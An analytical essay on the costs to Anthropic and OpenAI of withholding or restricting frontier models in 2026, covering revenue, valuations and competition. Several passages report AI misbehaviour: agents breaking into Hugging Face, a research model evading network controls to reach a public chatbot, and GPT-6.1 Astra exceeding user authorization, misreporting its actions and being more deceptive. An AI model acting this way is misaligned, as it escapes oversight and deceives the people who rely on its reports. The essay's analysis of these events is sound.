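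The list of partners makes it less likely that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly to prevent copying. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all develop AI models, and Anthropic gave each of them access before the public had anything comparable. This wasn't reckless, because Anthropic can hold a named partner to a contract more easily than an anonymous account. But a lab that mainly feared competitors learning from its model would be unlikely to give those companies early access.

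The harshest explanation is that the restriction was advertising. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls it a seven-year-old routine of "scare, hype, release", which would have begun with GPT-2. Anthropic confidentially filed for its initial public offering about a week before Fable 5 came out, and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* considers the launch carefully timed for commercial effect. Stratechery has some sympathy for the cynics but found Fable 5 impressive enough to think a cautious release was justified.

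The restriction certainly brought publicity, but it is harder to say whether publicity was a motive. Anthropic didn't fully control the timing, because Fortune had already revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak. A company that only wanted attention could have got most of it from the announcement, without limiting its partners to security work or putting so many more people on safeguards. These measures suggest that the safety concern was sincere, though they don't show whether Anthropic would have waited if it had had plenty of spare chips.

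### Record revenue without the best model

Anthropic's sales grew very fast while it withheld Mythos Preview. Its run rate had passed $30 billion by April 6 and, according to Anthropic (2026), passed $47 billion in May. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the company also made its first adjusted operating profit in the second quarter. A Mythos-class model was on general sale for only about three days of that quarter.

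The growth figures don't show that withholding cost Anthropic nothing, because we don't know how fast the company would have grown if it had released the model. Extending the figures by two months also leads to an absurd conclusion.

| Period in 2026 | Run rate, start to end | Approximate growth per month | Mythos-class model on general sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 6 | $9 billion to $30 billion | 45% | No |
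| April 6 to May | $30 billion to $47 billion | 30–70% | No |
| May to July | $47 billion to $65 billion | Under 20% | For about half of the period |

The middle range is wide because Anthropic didn't give the exact day in May. Factors other than withholding or releasing models very likely drove revenue throughout, and growth of 45 percent a month was very unlikely to last. Fast growth in April therefore doesn't show that withholding cost nothing, any more than slower growth after June shows that releasing Fable 5 hurt sales.

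Anthropic's older models were still selling very well. The company kept improving the models it sold, and released Opus 4.8 at the end of May. Claude Code ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, so developers could keep spending more without Mythos Preview. A dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude had also brought in customers. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that it won Anthropic admirers and helped cause a spike in usage that briefly made Claude the top app in the US App Store.

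The chip shortage may also have reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos Preview. If the model needed five times as much computing per token as an Opus model, then at five times the price each chip would earn the same whichever model it ran. In that case, if every chip was already busy, a general release would have added almost nothing to revenue in the short run. The fivefold computing figure is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much computing its models use.

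The announcement itself probably helped Anthropic keep customers, because anyone thinking of moving to OpenAI had just learned that Anthropic had a much better model and hoped to sell models like it. This could work only while customers expected to get such a model fairly soon, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if a lab withheld its best model permanently.

We can still roughly estimate the scale. At its stated run rates, Anthropic took in about $2.5 billion a month in early April and $3.9 billion in May, or roughly $3.2 billion on average. If a general release on April 7 would have raised revenue by 10 percent, Anthropic missed about $640 million in the two months until Fable 5. If it kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, as it did overall in the first half of the year, the lost profit would be about $540 million. With a 1 percent increase in revenue, the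 lost profit would be about $54 million.

Demand for Fable 5 after its release is probably the best guide to how large the increase would have been, but the evidence is mixed. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that by August even Anthropic's best model was having trouble attracting users, while businesses were trying to contain their AI spending by using models more efficiently. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi thought Fable 5 was the best model available to the public, but slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8 and often not worth the difference. But Anthropic said demand for Fable 5 had been hard to manage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. These accounts could both be true if subscribers on a flat fee used it heavily while businesses that paid by the token were more careful. In that case, an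 earlier release would have used a lot of computing without bringing in much money.

There is no sign that customers left in large numbers in April. That month Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), which cites data from Ramp, a corporate spending company. But OpenAI didn't release its answer until April 23, so customers had little reason to leave before then, and large companies often take months to change suppliers.

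Investors weren't put off either. On May 28 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, according to *Anthropic closes record $65B Series H at a $965B valuation* (2026). The new valuation was higher than the $852 billion OpenAI had reached in March. Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion.

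Anthropic's valuation is weak evidence that investors don't mind a lab withholding its best model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was promising a wide release of a Mythos-class model within weeks, so investors could expect the delay to end soon. The valuation had also risen by more than 150 percent in just over three months, which would have hidden any small discount for the restriction.

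### GPT-5.5 after 16 days

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is too little time to build a frontier model, so OpenAI must have been well on the way to the same capabilities before it heard about Anthropic's decision. Anthropic's staff had started using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 58 days before GPT-5.5 was released.

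A rival caught up in 16 days only if GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had both models attempt a simulated attack on a computer network. It reported in May that GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

Each model had only ten runs, which is very few. If the two models were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 37 percent of the time. The result is therefore consistent with both a real lead for Mythos Preview and no lead. Anthropic had also kept improving its model since April, so the comparison doesn't measure how far ahead it was on the day of the announcement.

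Even if the true success rates are 30 and 60 percent, the difference matters less to an attacker who can try again. Over five independent attempts, a 30 percent success rate gives an 83 percent chance of at least one success, and a 60 percent rate gives a 99 percent chance. Attacks on a real network are harder to repeat, because a failed attempt may alert its defenders. An attacker using GPT-5.5 would also have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. But it would be difficult to argue from this test that one of these models was far too dangerous to sell and the other was fine.

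The lag is longer if a rival has to match general ability rather than the specific skill the UK institute measured. On July 12, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model". This is one experienced user's judgment, made about three months after Mythos Preview was announced and a month after Fable 5 was released. So the lag was somewhere between two weeks and three months, depending on what we count as comparable.

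Some critics claimed that much weaker models could already do what Mythos Preview did. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding security flaws, reported in April that small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. The main objection is that AISLE showed the models only the relevant pieces of code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find them.

Suppose, for example, that a program has 10,000 pieces of code and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A small model shown only those ten might recognize nine. But if it also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound code, scanning the whole program will produce about 500 false reports along with the nine real ones, and somebody has to check them all. Recognizing a flaw is also easier than writing an attack that uses it, which Mythos Preview often did without human help. Critics can reply that attackers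 can write software that feeds a small model code in small pieces and automatically tests each alarm. This would narrow the gap between the small model and Mythos Preview, but the test didn't measure by how much.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that other developers would soon have these capabilities, and it wanted defenders to use the time before then. Some partners had had the model for several weeks by April 7, so their head start over GPT-5.5 was longer than 16 days. That is enough time to fix the worst flaws in a browser that updates itself, but perhaps not those in hospital equipment or old industrial systems. A small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic investigated and said the breach was confined to a contractor's systems.

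### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but added classifiers, separate AI systems that checked requests and answers for signs of danger. Opus 4.8, a weaker model, usually answered requests that touched on cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's head of product management for research said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In early data, at least 95 percent of sessions never needed the weaker model. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8.

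The safeguards also had a commercial cost. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, and users complained. It also required all customers, including some businesses it had previously promised to keep no data from, to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the retention policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

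On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models were unaffected.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner. Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

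Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same flaws. It also reported that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. If so, taking Fable 5 off the market did nothing to keep this ability from attackers.

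These are Anthropic's own tests, which cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the company had a strong interest in the result. Anthropic still maintained that Mythos 5, without Fable 5's safeguards, was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. So it wasn't contradicting its April claims, although the change in emphasis was awkward. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* suggested that a company risked giving up the moral high ground by arguing in its defense that its model was "not uniquely good" at hacking.

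The government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

### What the suspension cost

The suspension is closer than a voluntary delay to the experiment economists would want, in which a lab loses its best model for reasons unrelated to demand, because Anthropic didn't choose the date. It is still a poor experiment, because customers had had only three days to start relying on Fable 5 and knew that Anthropic was trying to bring it back.

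The immediate loss was probably small. Anthropic took in about $129 million a day at its May run rate. If Fable 5 would have added 5 percent to that, 19 days without it cost roughly $120 million, less than 1 percent of the company's revenue in the following quarter. Many customers would have gone back to Opus 4.8, which still earned Anthropic half as much per token. Subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, so Anthropic lost no extra sales to them for those days.

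Neither of Anthropic's announcements about the suspension mentions refunds or how many customers left. In July the company gave some subscribers $100 in credits, but these weren't compensation for the suspension. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* ties them to the end of a promotional period.

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't put a figure on the damage, judging by Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic warned investors that similar government action could happen again and seriously harm its reputation with customers, partners and investors. It also warned of "material revenue losses", but from a separate dispute, in which the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department labeled it a supply-chain risk. Government agencies supplied less than 1 percent of its revenue.

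In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch tried to estimate the effect by comparing its forecasts from before and after the order. Its central forecast for Anthropic's run rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but its low-end valuation forecast (the 10th percentile) fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and its estimated chance of an IPO by late May 2027 fell from 88 to 78 percent. When the government lifted the order, the low-end valuation forecast recovered to about $720 billion.

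These are one forecaster's opinions, and the central revenue forecast may have been too low, since Anthropic's run rate had already reached $65 billion by July. But the pattern makes sense, because losing one product for a few weeks hardly changes what a fast-growing company will earn, while learning that the government can switch off its best product overnight makes a very bad outcome seem more likely. A lab that withholds a model voluntarily doesn't create that risk, because it can end the delay when it chooses.

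Some customers may have left later. By August OpenAI's business sales were growing faster than Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, and Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. The suspension could have driven customers away, but so could Anthropic's introduction of a more expensive model with overcautious safeguards and an unpopular data policy, or OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The sales figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

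### How GPT-5.6 Sol changed Anthropic's plans

While Fable 5 was off the market, Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. Any hesitation was brief, as GPT-5.6 Sol was available by July 12, less than two weeks after Fable 5 came back.

Its effect is easier to see in Anthropic's subscription terms than in its revenue. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only a week, then charge subscribers by use. According to Willison, Anthropic wanted to gauge demand and its computing capacity before committing to offer the model cheaply. It postponed the change more than once, eventually to July 19. From July 20, it made Fable 5 a standard part of its more expensive Max and Team Premium subscriptions.

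Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed this to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps, to a lesser extent, the Chinese model Kimi 3. He asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription that didn't include the company's best model. Anthropic didn't give this as its reason, but the timing supports his explanation, because its chips were still scarce enough that it limited the $100 and $200 subscribers to using Fable 5 for half of their allowance. It also cut that allowance by a third when a temporary increase ended. People on cheaper subscriptions had to pay for Fable 5 by use once their $100 in credits ran out.

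## GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, a few weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol put pressure on Anthropic, OpenAI delayed its own next model, GPT-6 Astra. It released the model in September but reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a few users. It then shelved the following version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. From GPT-6 onwards, OpenAI uses the name Astra for its most capable models and Sol for cheaper ones meant for everyday work.

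| Model | Release in 2026 | Price per million input and output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | From September 3 | $10 and $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved September 28 | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | $2 and $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | $8 and $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | $2 and $10 |

### A late release with limits

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Astra wasn't involved, but its own test results soon worried OpenAI. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety rules. Roughly, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human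 help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. On September 3, it launched GPT-6 Astra to customers in Daybreak, its program for selected users, with subscribers and businesses to follow. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

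OpenAI released the model generally but restricted one of its abilities, which costs much less than withholding the whole model because most customers don't buy a model to find zero-day flaws. But the safeguards affected other customers too. OpenAI warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious link to security. In the API, a task stops if the monitoring system flags it. OpenAI was selling Astra partly on its ability to work unattended for long periods, so some of these interruptions would have weakened its main selling point.

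On November 5, OpenAI turned the restricted ability into a product by launching GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) calls it an addition to the company's enterprise range and reports that OpenAI's engineers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

The August delay probably cost OpenAI some sales without keeping models of Astra's general ability off the market. Willison called Astra "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor", and Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 without interruption since July 1. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of its rivals' releases and of new open-weight models. The restriction had a better chance of working for cybersecurity, because Anthropic was also limiting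 its strongest model in that field to vetted users, although the two labs had no agreement to do so.

### Pausing training

OpenAI also paused training, which has a different cost from withholding a finished model. A pause leaves existing models on sale but delays later ones, so the lab loses revenue only once it would have been selling them.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on August 28. On September 20, an internal research model that was supposed to be working offline got around OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

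OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a sum. One reason to believe this is that a pause in training doesn't normally reduce OpenAI's chip and data center bills, though the company could put some of the chips to other uses. Those commitments exceeded $665 billion by July, Deutscher reports, citing The Information.

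OpenAI put the computing needed to monitor a model during training and testing at roughly 20 percent of the inference (the running of the model) being monitored. This monitoring continues after a pause ends. If every job on a fixed set of chips needed it, about 17 percent of the chips would be used for monitoring. The real share is lower because the requirement doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's work.

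### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI shelved it because it tended to go beyond what users had authorized and didn't always report accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Citing the Wall Street Journal, Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did worse in two safety evaluations.

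GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at sticking with difficult tasks. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up, so OpenAI was withholding something it could have sold. But few businesses want an agent that takes steps nobody approved and then misreports them. Because some of the model's safety faults were also product faults, it would probably have earned less than its abilities alone suggest.

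The timing gave OpenAI another reason for caution. Its agents had been in the news for months, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for slower development, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A second embarrassing incident would have been expensive, so even a company that cared only about money would have expected less profit from a release. It's impossible to tell how much this affected OpenAI's decision.

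The usual argument that withholding is futile is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra than for GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, where the labs feared misuse by other people. The stated danger of GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behavior, so a rival doesn't recreate that danger by selling an equally capable model that stays within its instructions. A rival could still make OpenAI's decision futile by releasing a model with the same faults.

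### The best substitute still on sale

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI much less than the model's full value, because OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra. The cost of withholding a model is only the difference in value between it and the lab's best substitute.

Suppose that each of 1,000 customers would have brought OpenAI $100 of profit a month with the new model and brings $92 with the old one. If they all stay, OpenAI loses $8,000 a month, rather than the full $100,000 the new model would have earned. If 100 of them leave for a rival, OpenAI loses $10,000 a month from those who left and $7,200 from those who stayed. A fairly small number of departures can therefore cost more than the lower profit from customers who stay, and whether customers leave depends mostly on how the old model compares with what rivals sell.

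The gap was probably small for subscribers. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying users, 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. When a new model doesn't appear, OpenAI loses revenue from flat-fee subscribers only if they cancel, move to a cheaper plan or would otherwise have upgraded.

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it shelved the larger GPT-6.1 Astra. Schenck (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* that OpenAI claimed Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, although GPT-6 Astra remained more capable. The release gave OpenAI something new to show at its developer conference and gave customers a reason to stay.

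It is less clear that Sol made up for lost revenue. A developer who switches from Astra to Sol pays a fifth as much per token, so OpenAI takes in the same amount only if the developer uses five times as many tokens. As with Mythos Preview, the price difference matters less if running costs differ by as much. OpenAI may also have planned to launch Sol that day whatever happened to Astra. In that case it would have made Sol's sales anyway, and they don't offset the loss.

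A good cheap model also reduces what customers will pay for the expensive one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. Sol came within half a point of Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost, and many OpenAI staff used Sol by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If the same was true of the 6.1 models, fewer customers would have paid extra for GPT-6.1 Astra.

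### Seven weeks until GPT-6.2

Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reported that OpenAI gave no new release date when it announced in September that it was shelving the model. Customers therefore couldn't tell how long they would have to wait for a better Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale to ChatGPT subscribers and developers on November 17, 50 days after the announcement, at prices 20 percent below those of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card for the new models covers deception, one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1.

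If GPT-6.2 Astra did the job that OpenAI had intended for GPT-6.1, the effective delay was shorter than 50 days, because GPT-6.1 wasn't due until October. The delay was 47 days if GPT-6.1 would have launched on October 1, and 17 days if it would have launched on October 31. OpenAI's revenue run rate in late September was about $137 million a day. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised that by 5 percent, OpenAI missed between $116 million and $322 million in sales. The 5 percent is a guess, but even the higher total is only about 3 percent of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

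OpenAI's test results suggest that the gap in quality was modest too. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work with many steps, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored between the two, customers missed an improvement of less than 5.2 points on this test. Missing out on a lower running cost may have mattered more to them.

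OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. By subtraction, GPT-6 Astra was 0.3 points ahead of Fable, so the model OpenAI kept selling was about level with one of Anthropic's best. The comparison is imperfect because Fable's results exclude nine tasks that a fallback model handled.

However, thezvi considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available in late October and expected it to stay ahead at least until GPT-6.2 came out. If he was right, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just as GPT-6 Astra was falling behind, which is when a delay is most likely to lose customers.

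Google put less pressure on OpenAI because it was also holding back its new frontier model, so customers tired of waiting for OpenAI couldn't simply switch. Google announced the model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, two days after OpenAI's decision, but restricted access at first, according to Business Today. Argon was still in its evaluation period when thezvi wrote, and he doubted it matched Opus 5.5.

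Sales figures don't yet show whether customers left. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, while Anthropic's grew by 45 percent. But the quarter ended before GPT-6.1 Astra was due, so its absence couldn't have reduced those sales directly. The fourth quarter will also be hard to interpret, because it includes six weeks of GPT-6.2 and the effects of Opus 5.5.

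OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has offered some evidence that new models matter for revenue. According to Deutscher, he said that growth was slow in the first half of 2026 and picked up after GPT-5.6 Sol launched. But he also credited the company's coding tools and ChatGPT Work, its application for professional tasks.

### What investors paid

On September 29, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that the company was in talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The same day, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Neither figure shows that investors were unconcerned about the decision.

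The valuation was a price still under discussion. Investors had been considering OpenAI's whole business and could hardly have revised their view overnight. The revenue figure covered existing sales, and GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't due until the following month.

The revenue figure was also misleading. On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told its backers the figure was close to $50 billion. The two numbers differ mostly because they count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI excludes them from its main figure. Investors had tried to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to make the two companies comparable, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. A loss of a few hundred million dollars from one late model won't be visible in revenue reports that differ by $20 billion for the same company.

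OpenAI raised less money than it had sought, and at a lower valuation. It cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and received the first $11 billion on November 6. The total reached $15 billion within about a week, still at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That was 11 percent below the valuation discussed in September but 47 percent above March's $852 billion.

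The shelved model probably wasn't the main reason for the fall. Share prices of AI companies had dropped, and investors were worried about spending on data centers and about new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. Potential buyers of Anthropic's shares were also discussing a lower valuation, $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, according to Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026). That fall of 13 to 20 percent was larger than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic was selling what thezvi considered the best model. The two falls aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic had just published its prospectus and OpenAI's revenue had just turned out lower than many people believed.

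If, despite this evidence, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra caused the whole fall in valuation, it cost OpenAI about $1.6 billion in equity. OpenAI gave up 1.2 percent of the company to raise $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, and would have given up about 1.07 percent at $1.4 trillion. That cost is several times the sales estimated above but small for a company of this size. The smaller round may have mattered more, since OpenAI had hoped to raise at least twice as much and was losing more than $3 billion a month.

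OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that the company filed confidentially in June and that many people expected it to go public in the autumn, but it now plans to list in 2027. The fundraising talks began after the postponement and were under way by September 29, so the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra is unlikely to have caused the delay.

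## Research models kept inside the labs in late 2026

On November 24, a week after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. People at the two companies were debating whether to keep such models internal permanently. Doing so would be a much bigger step than shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI replaced within two months. A lab could afford it only if the model earned more through internal use than through sales, or if the lab could make up the lost revenue elsewhere.

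### What the employees said

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that the labs were struggling to make their best models safe enough to release and that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this. Others doubted it and wanted the labs to stop training new models. Keeping future models internal is a compromise between those positions.

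OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back at a cost, and gave the example of delaying pre-training (the first stage of training) for a recent model to allow for more security.

Mills gives no test scores, so we can't tell how far ahead the unreleased models are. Mills also doesn't say how many employees hold each view, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. Some gap between internal and public models is normal. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and get early training data on later ones months in advance.

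On the morning of the report, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. There is no evidence that the report caused the fall.

### What researchers expected in 2025

The idea of keeping the best models internal was already familiar in 2025, when Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers. Twenty gave a clear answer about what labs would do with models that could speed up AI research. Ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. By a broader count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

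Seven participants worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics and five came from elsewhere. The sample wasn't random, and Claude sorted the answers into categories, so the exact split of answers doesn't mean much and the participants' reasons are more informative.

| Reason | Interviews | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Internal use |
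| Scarce computing capacity | 10 | Internal use |
| Stopping the capability from spreading | 6 | Internal use |
| Need for revenue and investment | 10 | Release |
| Government intervention | 7 | Release |
| Business model and culture | 6 | Release, though it varies by lab |
| Outside customers' expertise | 4 | Release |
| Leaks and parallel discovery | 3 | Release |

These counts show how often each reason came up, not how much weight anyone gave it. Predictions of government intervention ranged from disclosure rules to one frontier lab researcher's forecast that "the FBI would raid them".

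### $100,000 of computing

A lab can use a model it also sells, so a model isn't worth withholding just because it is very useful for research. The lab also has to gain something from not serving customers or from being the only one with the model.

A lab frees up computing capacity by not serving a model to customers. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues gave a figure of $1,000,000 of salary for $100,000 of computing. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs, so $100,000 of computing used to serve customers supported about $667,000 of sales.

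| Use of $100,000 of computing | Sales or salary saved | Left after computing | Left after partner fees and marketing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access | $667,000 | $567,000 | $440,000 |
| Internal research | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Internal research is worth $333,000 more than selling, or $460,000 more if selling also involves fees and marketing. It would still be worth more if the researcher's figure were a quarter too high, because the break-even salary is $667,000, or $540,000 with the extra selling costs.

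A single research run can be much smaller than this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes one at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. He values it at roughly $1,250, based on Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, the run was worth more than selling the tokens if it saved the researcher two and a half hours. At the old price of Mythos Preview, the tokens would have sold for about $3,900, and the run would have had to save almost a full day. The model was unreleased, so nobody outside Anthropic knows what the run cost.

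These comparisons suggest that a lab that wanted only to make the best use of its chips would move some of them to research, but not all. If its margin stayed the same, Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion on serving customers in the third quarter. At ten to one, that much computing would have to replace $25 billion of salary in three months, which is the pay of about 100,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, far more than any lab employs. The first chips a lab moves may do the work of expensive researchers, but later ones will be worth less, and at some point customers will pay more for them than the research is worth.

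### A head start in research

Being the only lab with a model is valuable if rivals would have used it to speed up their own research. The value depends on how long rivals take to build a similar model. Suppose a new model makes a lab's research 20 percent faster, and rivals will match it in three months. If the lab keeps the model to itself, it does 3.6 months of work at the old pace in that time, while its rivals do three. The lab gains about 18 days of research, and after that everyone works at the higher speed.

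If rivals needed two years, the gain would be almost five months. Exclusive use therefore helps a lab most when it is already far ahead. It could also help if each model made the next speedup larger, so that a small lead kept growing. Six participants told Field and colleagues they worried that power would be concentrated in whoever automates AI research first, because no one could catch up. But rivals have internal models too, and if every lab is speeding up its research in private, none gains much of a lead from it.

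### Selling products instead of the model

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz argues in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that a lab with a narrow lead, as he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have, may do best to withhold its strongest model and use it to build software that competitors can't match with older technology. He expects competition from Chinese open-weight models, Google, Meta and SpaceX to push down the price of access to models, so that most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products and owns the computers that run them. He thinks a lab with a long lead should instead sell access at a high markup, and that labs that are tied should compete on products.

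Labs already compete with some of their API customers, through products such as Claude Code and Codex. Whether they should go further depends on how many markets they can enter successfully. Suppose a lab earns $1 million a month in API profit from software companies in each of 100 industries, and would earn $10 million a month from a successful product of its own in any of them. If withholding the model cost it all of the API profit, it would need ten successful products to break even. It would also start losing that profit immediately, while the products would take time to build.

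The estimate of ten out of 100 may be optimistic, because researchers in four of the interviews by Field and colleagues argued that outside customers can get more value from a model than the lab could alone, partly because labs know little about other fields. A lab could reduce the loss by continuing to sell its previous model through the API, but only while customers couldn't buy something better from a rival.

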